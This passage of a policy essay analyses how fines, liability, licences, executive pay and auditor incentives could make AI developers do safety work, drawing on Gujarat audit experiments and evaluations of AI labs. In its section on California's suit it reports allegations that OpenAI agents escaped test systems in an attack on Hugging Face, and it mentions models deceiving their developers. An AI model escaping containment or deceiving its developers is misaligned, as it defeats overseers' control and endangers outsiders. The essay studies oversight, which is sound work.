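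A public promise can also lead to a legal penalty later. A developer that announces an audit and misrepresents the result may break a consumer protection law or California's rule against misleading statements about a developer's framework. These laws give developers a reason to describe their audits accurately, but no reason to do well in them.

### When the harm exceeds the company's wealth

Lawsuits for damages could produce much larger payments than the statutory fines, since damages grow with the harm, but a company cannot pay more than it has. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) shows that a party that cannot pay for all the harm it might cause takes too little care and engages in too much risky activity.

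Suppose a developer worth $100 billion can save $100 million a year by skipping safety work, but skipping it raises the yearly chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe by 1 in 2,000. The expected harm to the public is $500 million a year, five times the saving. But the developer can lose at most $100 billion, so its expected loss is only $50 million a year. It therefore skips the work, and would do so even if the catastrophe were ten times worse.

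The problem is less severe for moderate disasters. The state laws define a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The largest developers could pay for an event near that threshold. A small company with a powerful model might not be able to, and even a large one might lose value before the victims collect. The Californian utility PG&E filed for bankruptcy in 2019 when it faced tens of billions of dollars in wildfire claims, and it later funded half of a $13.5 billion settlement with its own shares.

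One reply is to require insurance. If an insurer had to cover $200 billion of damage and could see whether the developer had done the safety work, it would charge a careless developer $100 million more each year, which cancels what the developer saves by skipping the work. If the insurer could not see the work, it would charge everyone the same, and the developer would have even less to lose from an accident. Shavell shows that compulsory insurance can reduce care in this case. Insurance therefore needs an audit to work. It would also need far more capital than insurers have offered for comparable risks. The United States requires nuclear plant operators to carry insurance and contribute to a shared pool, which together provide about $16 billion for one accident.

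The law professor Gabriel Weil proposed another remedy in a 2024 paper, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. When an AI system causes a small harm in a way that could easily have been a catastrophe, courts would award punitive damages that reflect the larger risk, so the developer would pay while it still has money. If skipping the safety work also raises the yearly chance of such a near miss by one percentage point, punitive damages of $5 billion per near miss would raise the developer's expected loss from $50 million to the necessary $100 million. Damages of $45 billion would make it bear the full expected harm of $500 million.

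Weil's proposal applies the informativeness principle to accidents. A near miss is a signal about the same effort that prevents a catastrophe, and near misses are much more common. The main obstacle is that a court would have to estimate how close the event came to disaster, and experts might disagree about this by a factor of a hundred. US constitutional law is also an obstacle, because the Supreme Court held in 2003 that punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation will rarely be acceptable. A near miss that did $10 million of damage might therefore support punitive damages of less than $100 million, a small fraction of the $5 billion required.

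A government can also require developers to hold a licence and withdraw it for poor safety work. A developer still cannot lose more than the company is worth, but it can lose its licence before any accident happens. For a developer worth $100 billion, mostly because of its future sales, a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing its licence is enough to offset a saving of $100 million. Even a moderately informative audit can therefore create a strong incentive when a licence is at stake. But the threat has to be credible, and a government that depends on a company's models may hesitate to shut it down.

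Existing rules fall well short of this. From 2027, Illinois will bar large developers from operating a frontier model unless they file a statement about their ownership and contacts, but the state does not assess the developers' safety before accepting the statement. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year. The FRONTIER Act has a similar requirement with a penalty of $10,000 a day.

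### California's suit against OpenAI

California's case is an early test of whether penalties after the event can be large enough to matter. The state is suing under its Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law. It acted quickly, opening an investigation in September 2026 and suing on 16 November, four months after the attack. Besides the $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, it wants them to return improperly obtained money and give up any profits from the alleged violations, according to Xinhua.

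The size of the civil penalty depends almost entirely on how the court counts violations. OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 incidents. If the court counted each incident as one violation by both defendants, the total would be about $400,000. To reach $100 million, it would have to find 20,000 such violations. It could do so because the complaint also accuses OpenAI of misleading the public, and a court can count each misleading statement as a violation. In a California case about pelvic mesh implants, the courts counted Johnson & Johnson's marketing materials this way, at $1,250 each, and the penalty after appeal was about $302 million.

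Making a developer surrender the profits from a violation may not be enough to deter it. If a court takes back exactly the $100 million that the developer saved, then *F* equals *S*, and the condition holds only if the state catches every violation. A developer that expects to avoid detection half the time still gains $50 million on average. To remove that gain, the court would have to add a penalty of at least $100 million.

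The suit's non-financial demands may matter more. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the Attorney General wants a judge to order the company to change its practices. An order to isolate its test systems properly would secure that safeguard directly, much like Holmstrom and Milgrom's restrictions on competing work, and the court could punish disobedience. But the order would do little for safety work that nobody thought to include in it.

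The two sides also disagree about what can be inferred about effort from the attack. OpenAI's spokesman told Boone that the suit appears to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. If careful and careless labs are almost equally likely to have such an incident, its likelihood ratio is close to one, and a penalty based on the incident alone would mostly punish bad luck. The California Attorney General's complaint partly answers this objection because much of it concerns conduct. It alleges that OpenAI deliberately left safeguards out of experimental models, ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it. If the state proves these claims, they are much stronger evidence of carelessness than the attack itself.

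A large judgment would raise the penalty that every developer expects, and a small one would confirm that such incidents cost developers little. Developers would learn less from either about their chance of being caught. Hugging Face noticed this attack and reported it, whereas an escape that harms no outsider may leave evidence only in the developer's own records. Under SB 53, a developer must report a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury, unless the event falls under another heading, such as a model deceiving its developer in a way that greatly increases catastrophic risk. Developers would probably not have to report many near misses. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors list loss of control without requiring an injury.

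PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that the state sued in June, before the Hugging Face attack, over the safety of ChatGPT. Florida seeks up to $10,000 per violation and names Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as a defendant. A penalty too small to deter a company can still deter an executive.

### Pay inside the company

The people who decide how much safety work to do usually bear only a tiny share of a corporate fine. Suppose an executive owns 0.1% of a company that saves $100 million by skipping safety work. The executive's shares gain $100,000, while a $1 million fine costs the executive $1,000. A board that catches one violation in six could deter the executive by making $600,000 of pay depend on the audit, whereas deterring the company would take a $600 million fine.

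That calculation understates what the executive can gain from speed. If skipping the work also gets a model out before a rival's and raises the value of a $500 billion company by 1%, the executive gains $5 million. The board would then have to put $30 million of pay at risk. Equity is usually the largest part of top technology executives' pay, so an ordinary safety bonus is unlikely to outweigh the gain from equity.

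Shares lose value after a serious accident, which gives their owners some reason to be careful. But shareholders can lose no more than their shares are worth, so the judgment-proof problem also applies to executives who own shares. After the 2008 financial crisis, the law professors Lucian Bebchuk and Holger Spamann argued for tying bankers' pay to the value of a bank's debt as well as its shares, because shareholders gain from risks whose losses fall on others. An AI company could do something similar by delaying part of an executive's pay for several years and cancelling it after a serious incident. US stock exchanges require listed companies to recover executives' bonuses if the accounts used to calculate them prove wrong, but they have no such rule for safety failures.

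There is little public evidence that AI developers tie pay to safety. The clearest example concerns cybersecurity. After a government review criticised Microsoft's security in 2024, the company told Congress that a third of the individual-performance part of senior executives' bonuses would depend on their work on security. This incentive is small compared with their stock awards. In the year before the change, its chief executive, Satya Nadella, received about $79 million, of which about $71 million was stock and about $5 million was the cash bonus.

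Stock market listings should make such arrangements easier to check. US securities rules require a company that sells shares to the public to disclose how it pays its top executives, including in filings such as the S-1 registration statement that Anthropic filed in 2026. The rules do not require it to disclose how it rewards the researchers and managers who make most daily decisions about safety. The board committees in the White House accord could also tie executives' pay to the auditors' findings, although none of the dated commitments concerns pay.

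Pay can also discourage people from revealing problems. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI's exit documents allowed it to cancel the vested equity of departing employees who refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. OpenAI said it had never cancelled anyone's equity, and it dropped the terms. Under those terms, a former employee who spoke honestly about safety could have risked more money than most safety bonuses would pay. Terms like these also weaken audits, because auditors depend on what staff tell them.

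Boeing's bonus plan is a better-documented comparison. Before the January 2024 accident, financial results determined 75% of the annual bonus score, and operational goals, including safety and quality, the other 25%. In March 2024 Boeing told employees that safety and quality would determine 60% of the score in its commercial aircraft unit. In its defence and services units, the financial share would stay at 75%, but the other 25% would depend only on safety and quality. For a commercial aircraft employee whose bonus was normally 10% of salary, about 6% of salary would therefore depend on safety and quality.

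The change shows that a large company can give safety most of the weight in its bonuses, at least after an accident has shown how expensive neglect can be. The effect of the bonuses is harder to judge because the Federal Aviation Administration had already stopped Boeing from increasing 737 MAX production and sent inspectors into its factories. Any later improvement could have come from the bonuses, the inspections or the production limit.

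## Whether auditors tell the truth and audits change conduct

The calculations so far have assumed that an audit has a fixed error rate. But the auditor, like the developer, is an agent with its own incentives. It bears the cost of looking closely, the government can't see how closely it looked, and it may earn more by reporting good news. If the auditor passes careless developers for these reasons, the signal is as weak as if the auditor lacked the skill to catch them.

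### What honesty costs an auditor

Suppose a developer pays its auditor $3 million a year, of which $1 million is profit, and would normally keep the auditor for another four years. If the developer switches auditors after a failing report, giving that report costs the auditor $4 million in future profit. The government can have a second team recheck some audits. If the team rechecks one in five and always recognises a false pass, an auditor caught giving one has to lose at least $20 million to remove the expected gain from lying.

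The developer may also offer the auditor more than repeat business. If it faces a $16.7 million fine for failing the audit, it gains by paying the auditor any smaller amount for a pass, and the payment could be a consulting contract rather than a bribe. The penalty for a false pass has to be about $103 million to deter an auditor that could collect nearly the full $16.7 million and keep the client. If the government doubles the developer's fine, the penalty has to rise to $187 million. Raising the developer's fine therefore requires a larger penalty for the auditor or more rechecks.

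Jean Tirole's 1986 paper *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* analyses collusion between a supervisor and an agent. To prevent it, the principal has to make reporting an unwelcome finding worth at least as much to the supervisor as the agent would pay to suppress it. So part of the incentive payment may have to go to the auditor. Rewarding only reports of failure would tempt the auditor to invent failures, so it is safer to reward reports that a recheck confirms.

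Few auditors could pay $103 million, so limited liability applies to them too. The government can address this problem by paying auditors more than their costs, so that they have something to lose, but this works only if someone checks on them. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires, where higher wages reduced corruption only when the chance of an audit was reasonably high.

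Letting the developer choose its auditor can weaken an audit even if every auditor is honest. Suppose the developer can try up to three auditors and report only a pass. If each auditor independently passes 90% of careful developers and 30% of careless ones, a careful developer will almost certainly get at least one pass, and a careless developer will get one 66% of the time. The smallest fine for lacking a pass that induces $10 million of effort rises from $16.7 million with one auditor to $29.2 million with three.

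### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on auditors' honesty comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where highly polluting plants have to submit an environmental audit every year. The plants hire and pay the auditors themselves. Duflo and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator on a two-year experiment with all 473 plants in two industrial regions that were subject to private audits. They randomly chose about half the plants for a reformed system with four changes:

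- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900) per audit, enough to cover the cost of the measurements.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

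Under the old system, plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, well below the estimated cost of doing one properly. Some auditors evidently did not take all the readings. For particulates, an air pollutant with a legal limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre, auditors reported that 73% of plants were just under the limit (between 75% and 100% of it). The engineers found only 19% in that range and 59% above the limit.

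The reform made false reports of compliance about 80% less common. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported higher pollution at plants in the reformed system, so the improvement did not come only from attracting more honest auditors.

The results across all pollutants can be used to estimate the audit's error rate, whereas earlier examples used invented rates. The table assumes that auditors never reported a compliant reading as a violation. Its last row applies the resulting error rates to a developer whose safety effort costs $10 million and who always passes the audit after making that effort.

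| | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings truly within the limit | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| Readings that auditors reported within the limit | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| Share of violations that auditors reported as compliant | 65% | 14% |
| Smallest fine that would induce the effort ($m) | 28.6 | 11.6 |

The reform also cut pollution, which was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the reformed system six months after the last audits. The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions, which fits the way the regulator used its powers. It could close a plant or cut off its water and electricity, and had disconnected about one plant in ten in the year before the experiment. But it kept the harshest penalties for extreme violations, so the dirtiest plants had the most to fear from an accurate report.

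This is good evidence that a more truthful audit makes an existing penalty more effective. It does not show whether audits and penalties should be strengthened together, because the researchers never varied the penalties. With better audits, the regulator could have achieved the same compliance with milder penalties, as recommended under the substitution view, or justified harsher ones.

The experiment also can't show which of the four changes mattered most. Duflo and colleagues found non-experimental evidence that paying auditors for accuracy helped, but they argue that the changes depend on one another. Without rechecks, a plant could still pay its assigned auditor on the side. If plants chose their own auditors, a reputation for leniency would still bring an auditor more business, even with rechecks. An assigned auditor who was paid too little might skip the measurements.

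### More inspections and more audits

At the same time, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan ran a second experiment in Gujarat on the regulator's own inspections, published in 2018 as *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*. In a sample of 960 plants, they more than doubled the inspection rate for a random half and had the extra inspections assigned at random instead of by the regulator. The penalties stayed the same. The extra inspections produced more citations for violations, but compliance rose only slightly.

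One reason is that the random visits found fewer extreme polluters, the only plants likely to face a costly penalty. The regulator's inspectors already concentrated on plants they expected to be dirty. The researchers estimated that inspections the regulator chose would reduce pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. This supports Holmström's suggestion that a principal can economise by investigating after a bad signal. The findings also count against replacing penalties with more frequent audits, since doubling the number of checks achieved little where no serious penalty was likely to follow.

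Benjamin Olken's 2007 study of Indonesian road building tested a much larger increase in the chance of a government audit, from 4% to 100%. Roughly 600 villages were each about to build a road with public money, and Olken told a random group of them before construction began that they would be audited. To measure theft, engineers dug samples from the finished roads and estimated what the materials and labour should have cost. The audits reduced missing spending by about 8 percentage points, from roughly 28% of the cost to 19%.

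The auditors read their findings aloud at a village meeting, so officials risked public shame. They also risked losing future projects and, in principle, prosecution. But auditors mostly found faults in procedure, which rarely proved theft, so about two-thirds of the missing spending remained even when an audit was certain. Officials also hired more of their own relatives on audited projects, which the audit was less likely to challenge. This is a form of the multitask problem, because officials who could no longer gain as easily in one way looked for another.

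### Inspections of workplaces and checks on callers

Penalties do not always have to be severe to change conduct. David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson studied workplaces in dangerous industries that California's safety regulator had picked at random for inspection between 1996 and 2006. They compared 409 of them with 409 similar workplaces that were eligible but not picked. Inspected workplaces afterwards had 9.4% fewer injuries and 26% lower injury costs. They found no sign of lost jobs or sales.

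Inspectors could fine employers for violations and require them to fix hazards. Employers also had a separate incentive to prevent injuries, which can raise the price of their compulsory accident insurance. The inspections therefore supplemented a payment that already depended on harm, so the result isn't evidence that audits would work without such a payment. Some of the improvement may have come from inspectors pointing out hazards that employers hadn't noticed, rather than from incentives.

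An American telephone fundraising company, studied in 2002 by Daniel Nagin, James Rebitzer, Seth Sanders and Lowell Taylor, also tied checks to payments. Its callers earned more when they reported more pledges, which gave them a reason to invent pledges. The company called some of the supposed donors back. In the experiment, it varied how many false pledges it appeared to catch, while the researchers kept a more accurate count. Many callers cheated more when the checks seemed weaker, but a substantial share did not.

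The callers who took advantage tended to be those who thought the company treated its staff unfairly. This supports complementarity, because pay that depends on an agent's own reports creates a temptation to misreport, which checks have to control. It also suggests that a principal can spend a lot checking people who would have been honest anyway. A developer that earned a bonus for reporting few safety incidents would face a similar temptation, since it could earn the bonus by looking less hard for incidents.

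### When checking reduces willing effort

Control can make people do less if they work well partly because they feel trusted. Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld tested this with a laboratory game in *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006). An agent had 120 points and decided how many to give up, and the principal received two points for each one. Before the agent chose, the principal could either set a minimum or leave the choice free.

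| Minimum the principal could impose | Average given with no minimum imposed | Average given under the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25 | 12 |
| 10 | 23 | 18 |
| 20 | 17 | 25 |

A weak minimum was the worst choice because it offended agents who would have given more and got little from those who would have given nothing. The strict minimum forced enough out of selfish agents to make up for what the willing ones held back.

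Later experiments found smaller effects. In 2012 Anthony Ziegelmeyer, Katrin Schmelz and Matteo Ploner repeated the games with the two lower minimums four times, with a total of 476 participants. Control still had hidden costs, but they were usually too small to outweigh its direct benefit. Wendelin Schnedler and Radovan Vadovic found in 2011 that people resent control less when it seems legitimate, for instance because it isn't aimed at one person. An audit duty that covers every large developer meets that condition better than a special investigation of one company.

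These games also differ from audits because a minimum restricts what workers can choose, whereas an audit reveals what they chose. In Dittrich and Kocher's experiment, workers raised their effort more in response to a higher wage when there was some chance of monitoring. The danger for AI companies is probably greatest among individual safety researchers, many of whom chose the job because they care about the problem. That danger is a reason to avoid trivial checks on their work, but a weak argument against auditing the company that employs them.

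### Who chooses and pays AI auditors

AI developers mostly choose their own assessors, as the plants in Gujarat did. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* says that AI safety claims rely entirely on companies' own evaluations or on vendors the companies select. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, treats the timing and depth of outside assessment as the developer's decision. The companies in the White House accord will hire their own auditors.

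Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* warns that many assessors are small and could come to depend financially on the companies they assess. Refusing payment solves only part of this problem, because an evaluator that needs access to a company's systems could lose it by writing a harsh report. METR, for example, receives access to AI systems and free use of them from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

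Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Anthropic has started to give a METR team access similar to an employee's, and also works with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. In December 2025, Accenture announced a partnership with Anthropic to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude and sell related services, so it has commercial reasons to stay on good terms with Anthropic.

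Conflict-of-interest rules catch some of these ties and miss others. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, examines the standard of the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators. He objects that its employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and that the standard can't stop a company from using future access to pressure evaluators. A job offer works like the side payment in the earlier example, except that it goes to an employee of the auditor and nobody has to mention the report.

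Close contact may bias auditors even without payment. Maurice Chiodo told Krywko that auditors with a desk and a staff badge start to see the company's employees as friends, which makes criticism harder. Lilian Edwards, a law professor, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". But auditors need access to people to understand the work, as Chiodo argues, so a developer can't avoid the problem just by keeping them outside. Rotating the auditors would help, but it would mean losing what each team has learned.

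### Registers and clearing houses

According to the Transparency Coalition, California's law AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors and forbids anyone not on it to offer or conduct an AI audit. An auditor that can lose its registration has a reason to be honest. The law works alongside SB 813.

A register of auditors may achieve little alone, as Gujarat's experience suggests. Auditors there already needed a certificate, which they renewed every two years. Each team had to include people with degrees in four relevant subjects, and no firm could audit a plant for more than three years running. The regulator could strike off auditors for inaccurate reports but had no routine way to find out which reports were false. Under these rules, auditors still falsely reported 29% of readings as compliant.

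The Transparency Coalition also relies on reputation, noting that a single fraud can destroy an auditor, as happened to Arthur Andersen after it approved the accounts of the energy company Enron. But that risk did not stop Andersen from approving the accounts. Enron paid Andersen about $52 million in 2000, roughly half of it for work other than auditing. The partners who dealt with Enron had much more to gain from keeping it as a client than most of the firm did.

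The clearing house that the Federation of American Scientists proposes is closer to the Gujarat reform. A federal body would accredit auditors, assign them to audits and finance the system from industry fees. Developers could then no longer pick a lenient auditor or withhold an auditor's fee. However, the fees would be opt-in, so a developer that feared a strict auditor could stay out unless a law or its customers made it take part. The clearing house would also need to recheck some of the auditors' findings to give the protection that the engineers provided in Gujarat.

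An auditor's independence is of little use if the audit covers the wrong things. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* lists eight factors that third-party assessment needs to be effective, and warns that it is still hard to build evaluations that measure what assessors want to know. It cites as a failure a 2021 New York City law requiring audits of AI hiring tools, which seems to have been too narrow in scope to change employers' behaviour much.

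That law let employers judge for themselves whether their software counted, and the fine for a first violation was at most $500. When Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers for a 2024 study, they found published audits from only 18. It is hard to tell how many of the others were breaking the law, because an employer with no published audit may not have used any software that the law covered.

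### Anthropic's redactions

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, is an unusually deep outside study of how much AI is speeding up research at an AI company. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a news summary of the assessment, a team equivalent to two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, conducted about fifteen interviews and studied internal data. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them.

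Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR could share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for those conclusions. The company said it removed confidential details that could help its competitors move faster, which is a plausible reason. Amodei has also said that Anthropic could not redact a finding just because it was unfavourable, and the company let METR publish the view that Anthropic's models might have crossed an early warning threshold. Anthropic had redacted nothing from the review by Jurkovic and colleagues the month before.

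The redactions matter even if Anthropic made every one in good faith, because outsiders can't check the conclusions against the evidence. A government, insurer or investor that wants to use the assessment must decide how far to trust METR. METR partly addressed this by negotiating the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and by listing the kinds of evidence it could not discuss. But much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another team might have reached a different conclusion from it. News reports such as Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) repeated the headline estimate to readers who had no way to judge it.

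A change to the study's scope may matter more for measuring safety effort, because the share of computing power that goes to safety is close to a direct measure of that effort. Bot Mutiny reports that METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer, and that Anthropic dropped this check partway through, before METR had reached any conclusion. In Gujarat, by contrast, plants could not cancel a reading after the auditor had arrived.

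The study also involved conflicts of the kind Bak-Coleman describes. According to Bot Mutiny, one member of the METR team had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work. METR also acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. These disclosures help readers judge the report but don't remove the incentives.

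### Whether companies act on the findings

In the field experiments, researchers could measure pollution, theft or injuries to see whether checks had changed conduct. There is no comparable measure for AI, but the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* looks for public signs that companies responded to evaluators' findings. It covers 449 evaluation reports that governments, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. Of the 179 findings that met its criteria for significant risk, 154 (86%) had no specific and proportionate response on the public record, such as a new safeguard that the company attributed to the finding.

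This probably understates how often companies react, because a developer may fix a problem quietly or avoid crediting an outside critic. But of the 211 adverse findings that the Belfer Center could track, policymakers had visibly taken up 40, and only one case involved binding action. Most of these evaluations carried no penalty, so the low rate of visible response is roughly what the models predict for an audit that affects no payment.

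### From factories and roads to AI developers

Gujarat's experience suggests that a government should not let developers choose and pay their auditors without anyone rechecking the work. That lesson should carry over to AI, because auditors in any industry want repeat business. The sizes of the effects are much less likely to carry over. The 80% fall in false reports came from a market in which 42 audit firms competed in the first year. Chemists and engineers already knew how to do the work, and another team could measure the results against a numerical limit.

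Very few organisations can audit a frontier developer. If only two are qualified to judge a particular risk, random assignment does little to separate a company from its usual auditor, and a government that disqualified one would lose half the auditors available for that risk. Scarcity has one advantage, since a developer that must have an audit can't shop around among dozens of lenient firms, but this holds only if the law rejects unqualified auditors.

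The stakes are also far larger than the cost of an environmental audit. Suppose a bad finding would lower a company's value by $500 million and the government rechecks one audit in five. An auditor that could collect $500 million for a false pass would have to risk losing $2.5 billion to be deterred, and no specialist evaluator has anything close to that to lose. Paying auditors for accuracy would still reward diligence, but the government would need other protection against collusion. It could, for example, appoint two auditors who report separately, so that a company would have to bribe both.

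Better auditors alone would probably change AI developers' conduct less than they changed the conduct of plants in Gujarat, because developers face weaker penalties. The plants reduced their pollution because the regulator might cut off their electricity, whereas a frontier developer in California, New York or Illinois risks a fine of $1 million for a first violation.

Rechecking factual findings is the part of the Gujarat reform that a government could most easily copy. A second team could draw a random sample of an auditor's findings about a developer, such as whether a test system had internet access or whether staff ran a promised test, and check them against the original logs. Rechecking could not settle a claim that AI has doubled the pace of research, because two honest teams might interpret the same evidence differently.
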